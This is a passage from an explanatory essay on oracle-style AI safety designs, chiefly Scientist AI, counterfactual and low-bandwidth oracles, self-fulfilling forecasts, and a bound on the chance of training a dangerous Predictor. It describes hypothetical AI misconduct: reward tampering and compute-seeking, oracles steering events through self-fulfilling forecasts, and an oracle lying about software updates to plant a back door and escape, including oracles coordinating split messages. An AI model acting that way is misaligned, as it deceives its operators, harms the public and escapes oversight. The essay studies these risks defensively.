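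They add that users have no way to give the system such a drive. This seems right about the Predictor but too strong about the whole system. Bengio and colleagues said in 2025 that they could turn probabilistic predictions into designs for experiments, which is part of how they expect Scientist AI to speed up research. A volcanologist could ask which of ten sensors would best distinguish theory A from theory B, then install it. The drive to find out would belong to the volcanologist, who answers to an employer and the law. This is better than an oracle having that drive, but the system would still be very effective at serving someone's wish to resolve uncertainty.

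### Why computers would still help

The Predictor can only approximate the posterior of 30 per cent, and Bengio and colleagues write that it gets closer "with more compute, not more data". A Predictor that had considered only some of the explanations for the volcano's tremors might answer 45 per cent. By the measure above, this answer is 0.05 from the target, and more computing would reduce the distance. A system that wanted a low J would therefore still want the computers, even though it would have no use for the sensors.

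The gain of 0.05 is small next to the 0.41 that the older oracle expected from its sensors, but the gain would be larger for other questions. Suppose someone asks whether the smallest prime factor of a particular 600-digit number ends in 7. The answer follows from arithmetic, so the exact posterior is 0 or 1. A Predictor that can't factor the number might reasonably assign a probability of 25 per cent, since large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often. Its expected log loss would be 0.56, which enough computing power would reduce to zero.

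In 2025 Bengio and colleagues named this kind of doubt "computational uncertainty" because more computation reduces it. They compare the search for good theories to mapping mountains with only an altimeter. The searcher learns the altitude only at the places it visits, so it can guess where other peaks might be but can't rule out a higher one elsewhere. They conclude that making sure every valid theory is considered would take more computation than is feasible. More computing power would therefore always be useful to a system trying to reach the lowest possible J.

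The Scientist AI proposal includes several ways to help the Predictor work with limited computing. It would supply the Predictor with all the theories that human scientists have already proposed, so that it at least doesn't overlook those. It would also penalize theories that need heavy computation, so Scientist AI is expected to use chemistry for large molecules instead of solving the equations of quantum physics. The Predictor's probabilities would have error bars, and the guardrail would act more cautiously when the bars are wide. These are sensible measures, but more computing would still lower J.

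A system that aimed for a low J could tamper with the program that calculates J and make it report zero, instead of solving the mathematical problem. Bengio and colleagues discuss reward tampering as a danger of AI agents, and cite a result that tampering with the reward and preserving oneself is the best strategy for maximising reward, wherever it is feasible. Fixing the dataset doesn't prevent this, because the machine that calculates J is part of the physical world, just like a seismometer.

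The fixed dataset therefore answers only the part of the 2012 worry that concerns data. The rest of the reply has to be that the Predictor doesn't have a low J as a goal.

### Accuracy as a training signal

Bengio and colleagues raise this objection against their own design. They write that a capable system trained to minimise prediction error might learn to influence the world it is supposed to model. They add that one might expect any capable system with a persistent goal to develop subgoals such as acquiring resources, and that "the prediction-accuracy goal is no exception".

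Scientist AI's designers answer this objection with consequence invariance, the rule that nothing in training may reward a Predictor for the effects of its answers. In 2025 they had contrasted reinforcement learning, in which an agent changes its surroundings to raise its reward, with training a Scientist AI, which changes only the numbers inside the network.

A kitchen scale may make the distinction clearer. A technician puts a one-kilogram weight on the scale, sees that it reads 1.02, and turns a screw until the error goes away. The scale becomes accurate without having accuracy as a goal. If a bigger workshop would allow a finer adjustment, only the technician has a reason to want one.

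There is also a more specific reason to think that training wouldn't produce a wish for computers. Suppose an early version of the Predictor had a slight tendency to exaggerate the risk of eruptions, and frightened governments would respond by buying it more hardware. During training, nobody acts on the answers, so no hardware arrives. The exaggeration moves the answer away from 30 per cent, which raises J, and the next adjustment weakens the tendency. Fornasiere and colleagues call such a training signal "myopic" because it concerns only the accuracy of the present answer given the data at hand. They also exclude objectives that look ahead to the system's future performance. Discounting was meant to make the 2012 oracle short-sighted about its own rewards. In the newer design, the training procedure is short-sighted instead, and if all goes well the Predictor has no rewards of its own.

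The argument is weaker against a Predictor that has somehow acquired accuracy as a goal in itself. In training, it would give the same answers as a Predictor with no goals, because honest answers would serve its goal. Both would score the same on the training objective J, so training would neither reward the goal nor remove it. The difference would show only later, if the Predictor had a chance to get more computers. A superhuman Predictor could recognise that chance, since it has to model computers, laboratories and the effects of its own answers. For cases like this, Bengio and colleagues fall back on a separate argument, that dangerous Predictors are rare and nothing in training favours them.

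Limited computing might make something like this goal more likely. The system does better if it spends its effort on the explanations that matter most, so its trainers will select an Explainer that is good at finding them. Choosing well what to calculate next doesn't amount to wanting more computing power, because those choices affect only the current calculation. But a component that makes such choices is much closer to wanting more computing power than a simple measuring device is, and only experiments could show how close.

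### No memory between questions

Bengio and colleagues offer a further safeguard that resembles Ord's reset. The Predictor is stateless, meaning that its output depends only on the current question and its context, and it keeps no writable memory between questions. It would struggle to carry out a plan that took dozens of conversations, such as winning over officials to acquire a data centre, because it couldn't remember the earlier ones.

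The Predictor could still pursue a goal, though the design makes this hard. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that pursuing a goal requires a persistent state that tracks it. But the network's weights persist, and they could store a goal. A chess program with no memory of its earlier moves can still play a whole game to win, because the current position contains everything it needs. Similarly, a Predictor with a fixed goal of acquiring computers could slant every answer toward that goal, and the state of the world would record its progress.

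The scaffold may also give the Predictor information about earlier queries. In the formal argument, the context for a guardrail query can include a history of earlier questions. The designers have a good reason to allow this, since a guardrail that considers each answer alone could miss a hundred small steps towards the same harm. But a history in the context functions much like a memory, so every addition weakens the protection that statelessness gives. The system's builders will have to decide how much history the guardrail needs.

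### Tools, and a rule against hoarding

A system that can search databases, run simulations and execute code would be much more useful than one that answers only from what it has learned. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold use such tools only if they reduce the error on the current question. The results may enter the Predictor only as context, and new documents must be contextualized first. If a learned component chooses the tools, they want its "success" to mean improving J rather than achieving some effect in the world.

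This last condition brings the compute motive back, and puts it in a component that acts. If one of the tools rents time on outside computers, a tool-chooser that learns from J would learn to rent as many as the scaffold allowed, because renting more tends to lower J. This needn't be dangerous, since the scaffold is code that people can read and its developers can cap the spending. But the safety then comes from the cap, which is a form of capability control, and according to the 2012 paper such controls are worth having but never sufficient. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a Scientist AI with tools outside their argument, and they warn that training the Predictor itself on live interaction, with feedback from its effects, would reintroduce the pressure they want to exclude.

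The designers could also have the guardrail check for hoarding. One of their examples of a harmful event H is the system causing economic, computational or political resources to build up beyond a specified threshold in a single actor, which may be the system itself. The guardrail would then withhold any answer estimated to raise the probability of H by too much. They argue that a Predictor could reliably get past the guardrail only by misjudging many answers in the same direction, whether or not it deceived its evaluators. This is more reassuring about scattered errors than about deliberate ones, because the Predictor that produces the answers also estimates their risk.

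Slow, legitimate growth is harder to handle. If the operators ask whether twice as many computers would make the answers more accurate, the honest answer is usually yes by the designers' own account, and operators who believe it may well buy the computers. The Predictor would then have gained hardware without any goal of acquiring it. A threshold low enough to catch the early stages of a takeover might also catch this purchase, and raising it enough to allow the purchase would allow many others.

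## A forecast that makes itself come true

An honest answer about computing power might lead operators to buy more of it. A forecast can go further and cause the very event it predicts. Imagine a regulator who asks an oracle how likely a certain bank is to fail within three months, and who publishes every answer. The bank is sound, and it has a 5 per cent chance of failing if its depositors stay calm. They do stay calm as long as the published forecast is below 20 per cent. At 20 per cent or above they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank then has a 99 per cent chance of failing. (Like the volcano, this bank is only an illustration.)

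A forecast of 5 per cent and a forecast of 99 per cent would therefore each be correct if the regulator published it. Machine learning researchers use the term performative prediction for a forecast that changes the event it forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues note that sociologists already knew the problem as the self-fulfilling prophecy, and economists as reflexivity.

### Why an accurate oracle would bring the bank down

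Here is the expected log loss for several answers, given how depositors would react to each:

| Published forecast | Chance that the bank then fails | Oracle's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.24 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.69 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.07 |

An oracle that minimises its expected loss will answer 99 per cent, and the bank will fail. It gives this answer because a bank that is almost certain to collapse is easier to forecast than one that will probably survive. The oracle doesn't need to lie or wish the bank harm. The engineer in the pump example could get the same advantage by breaking the pump with a hammer, but here the forecast itself causes the failure.

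The oracle has to predict how the depositors will react and choose its answer by the score it will earn. Developers who kept whichever version had the best published record, a practice that consequence invariance forbids, would produce the same result unintentionally. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues warned that even a purely predictive AI might in effect be free to choose among several self-fulfilling prophecies.

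### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove this incentive. They deliberately assumed the worst, treating the oracle as arbitrarily intelligent and supposing that at least one of its possible answers would get it released, which would earn it the highest possible reward. One of their two designs, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers. The other, the counterfactual oracle, can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. For the bank, it would work like this:

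1. The regulator asks whether the bank will fail within three months, and the oracle writes down a probability, o.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. Say it does so one time in a hundred.
3. If the device leaves the answer alone, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operators shut it down. Only then does the regulator read the answer.
4. If the device erases the answer, no person ever sees it. An automatic system keeps a private copy, waits three months, checks a source chosen in advance to see whether the bank failed, and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule.

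Let F be 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, let E be the event that the device erases the answer, and let I be 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. The oracle's reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where S is the scoring rule. Its expected reward is the chance of E multiplied by the expected score given E. The oracle can't change the chance of E, so it does best by maximising the expected score given E. A proper scoring rule makes the best answer o = E(F | E), which is the chance that the bank fails given that the device erased the answer. (The first E in that formula stands for an expected value.) Depositors can't react to an answer that nobody reads, so E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) whatever the oracle writes. The best answer is therefore 5 per cent, and there is only one.

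If the oracle wrote 99 per cent and the device erased it, the bank would still have only a 5 per cent chance of failing, and the expected loss would be 4.38 instead of 0.20. The oracle can't give the 99 per cent answer only when the regulator will read it, because it has to write the answer before it knows whether the device will erase it. The same reasoning applies to escape. An answer that persuaded the regulator to free the oracle could work only after the oracle had received its score of zero and the episode had ended.

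This design doesn't limit how much information the oracle can give. Armstrong and O'Rourke would let people ask many questions at once and add up the scores, so the regulator could ask about every bank in the country. The regulator could also ask which bank is most likely to fail, and how likely that failure is, using a scoring rule that gives a higher expected reward for naming a more likely event.

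This assumes that the oracle's only goal is the reward and that it can't manipulate the automatic checker. An oracle with another goal could still write answers that further that goal, because the regulator reads most of them.

### What an unread forecast costs

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a device erased the forecast before investors could read it, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When investors read the forecast, each company made 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 and was predicted to make 6 therefore made 7.8.

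The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. Under the experiment's formula, a network that perfectly predicted profits when nobody read the forecast would be wrong by 30 per cent of that profit whenever people did read it. The average squared error would be about 19, so the network would typically miss by 4 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 25. The experiment shows that the design can make published forecasts inaccurate, but it provides little evidence about safety because a network this simple could not manipulate anyone.

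The size of this error depends on the question. The forecast for the sound bank stays accurate, because publishing a 5 per cent chance of failure leaves depositors calm. But suppose a weaker bank has a 30 per cent chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. The counterfactual oracle answers 30 per cent, the regulator publishes it, depositors panic, and the chance of failure rises to 99 per cent. The published forecast is then badly wrong, even though the oracle did what its reward encourages.

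In other cases people want a forecast that ignores its own effect. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) points out that someone who asks an oracle about future risks wants warnings that prove false because people act on them. If the weak bank's owners could quietly raise more capital, "30 per cent if nobody does anything" would be the forecast they needed.

An automatic system must also be able to check the outcome without anyone reading the answer. This is easy for a bank failure, which appears in an official register. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the harder example of whether a medical treatment will work. The answers people read would be useful only if somebody still tested the treatment whenever the device erased an answer. The design is therefore expensive for questions that are expensive to test, and nearly useless for questions such as whether a theory of consciousness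 is true.

Learning is also slow, because the oracle gets feedback only from erased answers. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle must answer about 50,000 questions to get feedback on 500.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle after the device has erased the first one's answer. Suppose the regulator always does this and publishes the second answer. The first oracle can predict this, so its forecast for the "unread" case is a forecast for a world in which depositors read the second oracle's answer. If it predicts that the second answer will be 99 per cent, its own best answer is 99 per cent too. The regulator wants the chance of failure when the device erases both answers, but the first oracle is no longer rewarded for estimating that.

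### Erasure inside the oracle's own model

Holtman's version of the counterfactual oracle never discards a real answer. The oracle learns from the real world, which Holtman calls the learning world, and chooses its answer in a modified copy, the planning world, where people always see a blank screen whatever the oracle says. It finds the answer that would best predict the bank's fate there and shows it to the real regulator. For the sound bank, it again answers 5 per cent.

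The regulator now gets an answer every time, but the learning problem is harder. The oracle has to predict what depositors do when the screen is blank, and its records contain no blank screens because it has answered every question. Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures supply this missing evidence. Holtman suggests using periods when people asked the oracle about something else, since an answer about the harvest tells depositors as little about the bank as a blank screen does. The substitute answer has to be uninformative, though, because a forecast about a rival bank might frighten the same depositors. Holtman also repeats the warning about second oracles, because people in the planning world might respond to a blank screen by consulting one.

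### Imagining the system away

Scientist AI's designers similarly suggested in 2025 asking about an imagined world without the system or its effects, such as one where someone immediately deletes its output. They wanted to stop an AI from, for example, influencing an election by predicting the result. They credited the method to Armstrong and O'Rourke and to a 2023 paper by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues.

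Scientist AI needs no erasure device, because its training does not reward it for what happens to the bank. But a question about an imagined world can contradict the data. A conditional probability is the chance that the event and the condition are both true, divided by the chance that the condition is true. If the condition is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and any answer fits the training objective equally well. "Suppose someone deleted this answer before anyone read it" avoids the problem, because that could easily happen. But "Suppose nobody had ever built Scientist AI" may contradict thousands of records in the dataset. The Predictor could then answer 5 per cent or 99 per cent without penalty, and it would again be free to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts.

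Bengio and colleagues recognized the danger of a forecast that makes itself come true. They want each question to have a single valid answer, because a hidden agent inside the system could otherwise choose among the valid answers to steer events. They would reject questions whose premises are impossible or extremely unlikely, and use a second copy of the system as a guardrail. The first copy would forecast as if nobody would hear its answer, and the second would consider the effects of people hearing it.

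### "What if you answered 99 per cent?"

In the questions that replaced the imagined world in 2026, the trainers specify an answer and the Predictor has to consider that answer's effects. For the sound bank, the right reply is 5 per cent if they specify 5 per cent, and 99 per cent if they specify 50 per cent. Each question has one right reply, so the Predictor can't choose between self-fulfilling forecasts when answering it.

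In Bengio and colleagues' formal argument, these questions use the notation do(answer = q), which means that someone sets the answer to q from outside, as opposed to observing that the system answered q. If a good forecaster says that a bank will almost certainly fail, this is evidence that the bank made bad loans last year. A forecast that someone sets to 99 per cent by hand is not evidence about the loans, but it can still start a run on the bank. The argument therefore requires that a do() statement change the Predictor's view of the future but never its view of the past. It also requires that no training signal flow back through the released answer into the Predictor.

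The Predictor has to learn how people react to forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which a forecast affects its own outcome and adding the results to the data. Like Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures, these would supply evidence about what different releases cause. The formal argument also assumes that every future event follows a causal mechanism that some past event followed, so records of old bank runs should help. But no past run followed a forecast by a machine that depositors thought nearly infallible. Suppose the Predictor wrongly estimates that depositors will ignore any forecast below 40 per cent. It will then rate a 30 per cent forecast for the weak bank as safe to publish, and the run will follow. Fornasiere and colleagues call the accurate evaluation of questions about a forecast's effects an open problem.

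Once the Predictor can answer these questions, the scaffold looks for a forecast that remains correct after its release. The condition is

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

Here y is the statement that the bank will fail and x is the context. A value of q that satisfies this condition is called a fixed point. The scaffold could find fixed points by trying each possible answer, since the Predictor returns only a fixed number of binary digits. Here are the results for the two banks, and for a third that the government would rescue if the published forecast reached 20 per cent:

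| Bank | Chance of failure if the forecast is below 20% | Chance of failure if it is 20% or above | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5% | 99% | 5% and 99% |
| Weak | 30% | 99% | 99% |
| Rescued | 30% | 2% | None |

The weak bank's only fixed point is the one that destroys it. A consistent forecast can also have more influence than an inconsistent one. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, the fixed point for the company that would have made 6 is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Publishing a forecast of 10.5 would raise the company's profit by 4.5, while the counterfactual oracle's forecast of 6 raises it by 1.8.

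For the third bank, Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold release the forecast that comes closest to meeting the condition. In whole percentages this is 19 per cent, which is 11 points below the real chance of 30 per cent. A forecast of 30 per cent would miss by 28 points, because the government would step in and cut the chance to 2 per cent. The rule therefore favours a forecast that is too low by the Predictor's own estimate, and just low enough to prevent the rescue. The guardrail wouldn't block it, because it compares releasing the forecast with saying nothing, and the bank has a 30 per cent chance of failing either way. The designers say only that the scaffold "can" choose like this, and they allow it to use other criteria, which this case gives a good reason to do.

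It is also unclear which number the system in the safety theorem would release. When Bengio and colleagues define harmful events, they take the released number to be a fixed point, at least approximately. When they define the guarded Predictor that the theorem covers, the number is the Predictor's plain answer to the original question, with no do() in it. The plain answer depends on what the Predictor expects the system to release. If it considered every release equally likely, its answer for the sound bank would be

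0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.99 ≈ 0.80

Publishing a forecast of 80 per cent would be inaccurate and would also start a bank run. The guardrail should catch this if someone has listed bank failures as a harm, because publishing the forecast would raise the log-odds of failure by about 7.5.

The March 2026 overview draws on Armstrong and O'Rourke here, while the formal argument cites as an inspiration the "counterfactual disconnection" approach in a 2017 paper on containing AI by James Babcock and colleagues.

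### A symmetry test for hidden preferences

The fixed-point condition concerns the released number. The designers also need to know that training hasn't made the Predictor prefer one future over another, and they offer a mathematical version of consequence invariance to address this.

Take all the ways the world's history could go, and rearrange them so that each is swapped with another that has the same past and that the prior considers equally likely. Call the rearrangement σ. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

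Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

The Predictor must give the same probability to two futures that are on an equal footing, such as heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss next year. The training objective must also treat them alike, so it must satisfy J(Q) = J(σQ), where σ swaps the two futures.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior passes this test. A useless Predictor that answers 50 per cent to everything also passes, because the test detects favouritism, not inaccuracy. A partly trained network would usually fail because its ordinary errors are lopsided, so the designers apply the requirement to the training process and its objective instead of to every Predictor produced during training.

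A random walk shows how a forecast can make itself come true. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at each tick. The published forecast sets the odds, so if the system forecasts a 60 per cent chance that the next step goes right, that becomes the actual chance. The odds can't go below 25 or above 75 per cent, but any forecast between those limits makes itself come true.

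A Predictor that secretly wanted the marker at +3 could forecast 75 per cent when the marker was to the left of 3 and 25 per cent when it was to the right. The marker would hover around 3 and every forecast would be correct, so checking the forecasts against the results would never reveal the Predictor's goal.

The symmetry test does expose it. Let σ be a mirror that swaps left and right, which is a fair swap because the walk treats them alike. An invariant Predictor must then satisfy

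Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

where z is the marker's position. If it says 75 per cent at +1, it has to say 25 per cent at −1, and at 0 it has to say exactly 50 per cent. The Predictor aiming for +3 says 75 per cent in all three places, so it fails.

Bengio and colleagues admit two limits. First, the test doesn't catch steering towards a target that the mirror leaves in place. A Predictor that forecasts 75 per cent to the left of 0 and 25 per cent to the right passes while steering the marker towards 0. A Predictor can also pass while pulling the marker towards +3 on the right, as long as it pulls equally hard towards −3 on the left. Second, the strength of the protection depends on how many symmetries there are and on whether the swapped events can be stated in the language of the Predictor's questions. Bengio and colleagues call this second limit a critical caveat but don't analyse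 it.

A second example adds symmetry by putting the marker on a circle and starting it at a random point. No position is then special, so an invariant Predictor can't steer towards any of them.

A bank's possible outcomes are much less symmetrical than a marker's positions on a circle. Failure and survival have different causes and consequences, so swapping them wouldn't give an equally likely world, and the test doesn't require the Predictor to treat them alike. However, the designers also count as a symmetry any swap between fixed points that are equally likely under the prior. Training that passed the test therefore couldn't favour releasing 99 per cent over releasing 5 per cent if the prior gave the two releases equal weight. If the prior gave one of them more weight, this symmetry would no longer apply.

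The test is also hard to apply from outside, because an auditor would have to find a symmetry that moves the events in question to catch a violation. Bengio and colleagues describe the requirement as difficult to certify from a system's behaviour, and hope instead to build an objective that satisfies it by definition. One construction they suggest scores the Predictor's explanations of past records separately from its forecasts, and prevents errors in the forecasts from changing the explanations. The Predictor would learn why depositors panicked in earlier bank runs and apply that to the present bank, but its forecasts about the present bank could not change its explanations of the earlier runs. They haven't yet shown that this construction passes the formal test.

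### Someone still has to choose

Even if the Predictor has no preferences, the scaffold must still choose between two correct forecasts for the sound bank. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a choice that ignores the consequences, such as the forecast that "commits the least about the future". This most naturally means the less certain forecast, which for the sound bank is 5 per cent, so the bank survives only by luck. At another bank, depositors might react to the forecast in such a way that publishing 1 per cent makes the chance of failure 1 per cent and publishing 50 per cent makes it 50 per cent. The same rule would then pick 50 per cent. An oracle seeking a good score would pick 1 per cent and save the bank, but only as a side effect.

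In the formal argument, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold consider a forecast's consequences. It must choose among fixed points by explicit criteria that people have audited, and one acceptable criterion is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted chance of harm. This criterion selects 5 per cent for the sound bank and 1 per cent for the moody one. The scaffold then steers events by its choice of forecast, which the designers work hard to keep the Predictor from doing. They accept it in the scaffold because people can read the code that does the steering.

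The person who writes the scaffold's code may have the same incentive as the score-seeking oracle. A company that uses its track record to sell forecasts would benefit if the scaffold preferred fixed points close to 0 or 100 per cent. An auditor could spot such a rule more easily than a similar preference inside a neural network, but only if somebody requires the audit and the auditor understands why the rule matters.

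Harm is also a poor guide when people disagree about which outcome is worse. Suppose that forecasting a 70 per cent chance of a candidate winning an election would encourage her supporters enough to make the forecast true, and that forecasting 30 per cent would discourage them enough to make that true instead. Both forecasts are fixed points, and they are equally uncertain, so the rule of choosing the least committal forecast can't decide between them. A neutral designer couldn't list either result as a harm. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested that a guardrail should withhold predictions that would influence elections, and here withholding the forecast does seem better than letting the scaffold favour one candidate.

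For the banks, the scaffold could avoid the choice by releasing the forecast that assumes nobody will see it, labelled as such. The guardrail already estimates harm on the assumption that the system says nothing, so the same kind of question would give the counterfactual oracle's answer without erasing anything. This would work well for the sound bank, but depositors at the weak bank who read "30 per cent if nobody sees this forecast" would probably still withdraw their money.

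## An oracle that lies to serve hidden aims

People can at least read the code of the scaffold that chooses between self-fulfilling forecasts, but an oracle with its own aims might make the same kind of choice in secret. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom feared in 2012 that an oracle with preferences about the world would slant its answers to get what it wanted, or persuade its keepers to free it.

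Suppose a power company asks an oracle whether each software update from its contractors is safe to install on the computers that run the grid. The oracle wants access to computers outside its box. It notices that thirty of the updates each contain one piece of a back door, a hidden way into the company's machines that works only if the company installs all thirty. The company hasn't noticed, so the oracle can get access by answering "yes" for each of the thirty.

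### Short answers, spot checks and second opinions

One remedy from 2012 allows the oracle to answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which makes it hard for the oracle to talk a gatekeeper into anything. The limit weakens over many questions, because twenty such answers could spell out any of about 3.5 billion messages, although the operators choose the questions and would probably notice answers that made no sense. The limit does not protect the power company, because its question already describes the update and a one-word lie is enough.

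The company could hire engineers to take apart a random sample of the updates that the oracle approved. If they examined 1,000 out of 10,000, they would have a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the thirty pieces. But they might not recognise it, because a piece that does nothing by itself looks much like ordinary code. A scheming oracle would also be careful to give correct answers about anything the engineers could verify.

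A second opinion from a different oracle is harder to beat, because lying oracles that can't communicate have to guess each other's lies. But second opinions work badly if the oracles can say little more than "yes" or "no", because there is hardly anything to guess, and two oracles with the same aim would give the same answer. They might well have the same aim if the same developer had trained them in the same way.

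Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also considered making an oracle indifferent to whether anyone reads its answer, by adjusting its utility function so that it expects to do equally well either way. It would then have nothing to gain by writing for a reader. The counterfactual oracle design gets a similar result by giving no reward for answers that people read. But the 2012 version needs a utility function that somebody can edit, and nobody knows how to find one in a trained neural network, if it has one.

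### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke developed the idea of short answers into a full design, the low-bandwidth oracle. Its designers draw up a list of permitted answers, none of which could lead to the oracle's release. If they want it to write free-form answers, they estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and accept only shorter answers.

The oracle's reward depends on what happens after it answers. Suppose that L names 32 companies and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. The reward is

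R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of permitted answers and r(o) is the rank that the chosen company turns out to have. Naming the best performer earns 1, naming the second best earns 30/31, and naming the worst earns nothing.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also wanted to use the design where nobody can define success in advance. To choose a research project, people would fund the oracle's pick and another project drawn at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its pick turned out in their judgement, which could be entirely subjective. This is a flexible way to ask hard questions, but the oracle would get the same reward for a project that only looked successful as for one that was. Scientist AI's rule of consequence invariance forbids rewards of this kind.

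People always read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so the oracle can also earn a reward by giving an answer that comes true because people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend "top answer preserving" questions, for which the best answer is the same whether the oracle speaks or leaves a blank.

The reward must also be episodic, so that the oracle tries to maximize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are safe one by one but dangerous together. Using several oracles can bring the problem back. Suppose the designers trust any message of 5 binary digits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They ask one oracle for the first 5 digits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. But even if all 32 short messages are safe, some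 of the 1,024 pairs may not be. If the designers can judge the halves only once they have both, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both collect the reward for escaping.

The power company is in the same position. It can't judge the oracle's verdict on the first update until it knows what the other twenty-nine do, so even if it used a new oracle for each update, each one might find it worthwhile to contribute its piece.

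### The 2026 argument that liars are rare

The 2012 paper already favoured a bare probability as an oracle's output, and Scientist AI adopts it. A Predictor could still lie by reporting a 1 per cent risk where an honest one would report 40. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce such a Predictor, and mostly don't try to detect its lies.

In the Scientist AI version of the story, the company asks how likely each update is to work as its makers describe. The guardrail then estimates whether releasing the answer would make a harmful event H, outsiders taking control of the grid, more likely. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, after passing through its own guardrail, would still raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, a limit for the whole deployment. The baseline is a system that always returns "noprediction". If the chance of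 H is 0.1 per cent under that baseline and A_safe is 1, a Predictor is dangerous when its guarded answers bring the chance above about 0.27 per cent. These probabilities come from the exact posterior, not the unknown truth, so a Predictor that matched the posterior would not count as dangerous even if the posterior missed a hazard and outsiders took control of the grid.

The argument covers harms that require many underestimates of risk that fit together, or a few enormous ones. The back door is one such harm, because the guardrail has to pass thirty updates that it should have stopped. Bengio and colleagues think intention can be recognised even when nobody can observe it directly, because it reliably produces outcomes that behaviour without an aim would almost never reach.

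The next claim is that Predictors with such a pattern of errors are rare at every level of loss (the value of the training objective J). Bengio and colleagues divide all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their overall distance from the posterior. They look at the distribution of Predictors that random initialization produces, before training, and ask what fraction of each band is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these fractions. If 1 in a billion is dangerous in one band and 1 in 10 billion in every other, R_shell is 1 in a billion.

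Training then moves the Predictor from band to band, and it might favour dangerous Predictors over harmless ones with the same loss. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction of any band at any step. If C_bad is 1,000, a band where 1 in a billion was dangerous at the start never has more than 1 in a million. Under consequence invariance, no training signal depends on the effects of the Predictor's answers, so nothing directly rewards the pattern that opens the back door. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect C_bad to be small.

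The theorem combines the two quantities:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

P(dangerous) is the probability that a training run has produced a dangerous Predictor at any given step. Within every band, the dangerous fraction is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average over the bands, so it can't exceed that bound. The theorem also assumes that training never reaches Predictors that initialization had no chance of producing.

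Suppose that H requires thirty wrong verdicts, and that each Predictor in a band has an even chance of getting each verdict wrong in the dangerous direction, independently of the other verdicts. The fraction of Predictors that get all thirty wrong in that direction is then 0.5³⁰, or about 1 in a billion.

| Wrong verdicts needed | Dangerous fraction before training | Limit if training enriches it 1,000 times | Limit if training enriches it 100 million times |
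|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | No useful limit | No useful limit |
| 10 | About 1 in 1,000 | 98% | No useful limit |
| 30 | About 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million | 9% |
| 60 | About 1 in a billion billion | About 1 in a million billion | About 1 in 12 billion |

The argument protects best against elaborate harms and gives no protection against harms that need only a single wrong answer. If one update contained the whole back door, the company would need the Predictor to be right about that update. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, but if C_bad is above 1/R_shell, the limit exceeds 100 per cent and rules nothing out.

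In a more dramatic example from Bengio and colleagues, a chatbot for people with mental health problems could gradually harm 100 users only if its guardrail misjudged about 100 turns of conversation with each. If 1 Predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They add that the 1 in 100 figure is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

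### One gap that causes thirty errors

These numbers depend almost entirely on the errors being independent, and there are ordinary reasons to doubt that they are. A Predictor could learn a great deal about software without learning that releasing its answers changes anything. It would then give the same risk of H for answering as for staying silent, so the guardrail would pass all thirty updates. This gap in its knowledge would produce thirty errors in the same direction, even though the Predictor has no hidden aim.

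If 1 in 10,000 Predictors in some band had this gap, the dangerous fraction there would be about 100,000 times the estimate that assumes independence. Enrichment by 1,000 would then allow a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous Predictor. The designers require J to give real weight to questions about the effects of releasing answers, so training should eventually close this gap. But the theorem covers every step of training, including those before the gap has closed.

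An appendix to the formal argument replaces independence with geometry. For a band B at training step t, it gives the limit on the dangerous fraction as

exp[K_B(t) + K_B^μ + ln N_H(B) − d_B Ψ_B]

The first three terms make danger more likely. K_B(t) measures how strongly anything visible to the training algorithm, such as its gradients, happens to pick out dangerous Predictors. K_B^μ measures how much random initialization favors them, and N_H(B) counts the different patterns of error that could bring about H. The last term makes danger less likely. In it, d_B is roughly the number of independent ways a Predictor in the band can deviate from the posterior, and Ψ_B measures how unusual a dangerous deviation is.

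Bengio and colleagues work out the last term for the case where deviations point equally often in every direction. If there are 10,000 directions and the back door depends on 30 of them, those 30 would receive on average 0.3 per cent of a Predictor's total squared deviation. If H requires them to receive at least 10 per cent, their formula puts the fraction of Predictors that qualify below 10⁻⁵⁶¹. A real Predictor can have vastly more than 10,000 possible questions, which would make the fraction even smaller.

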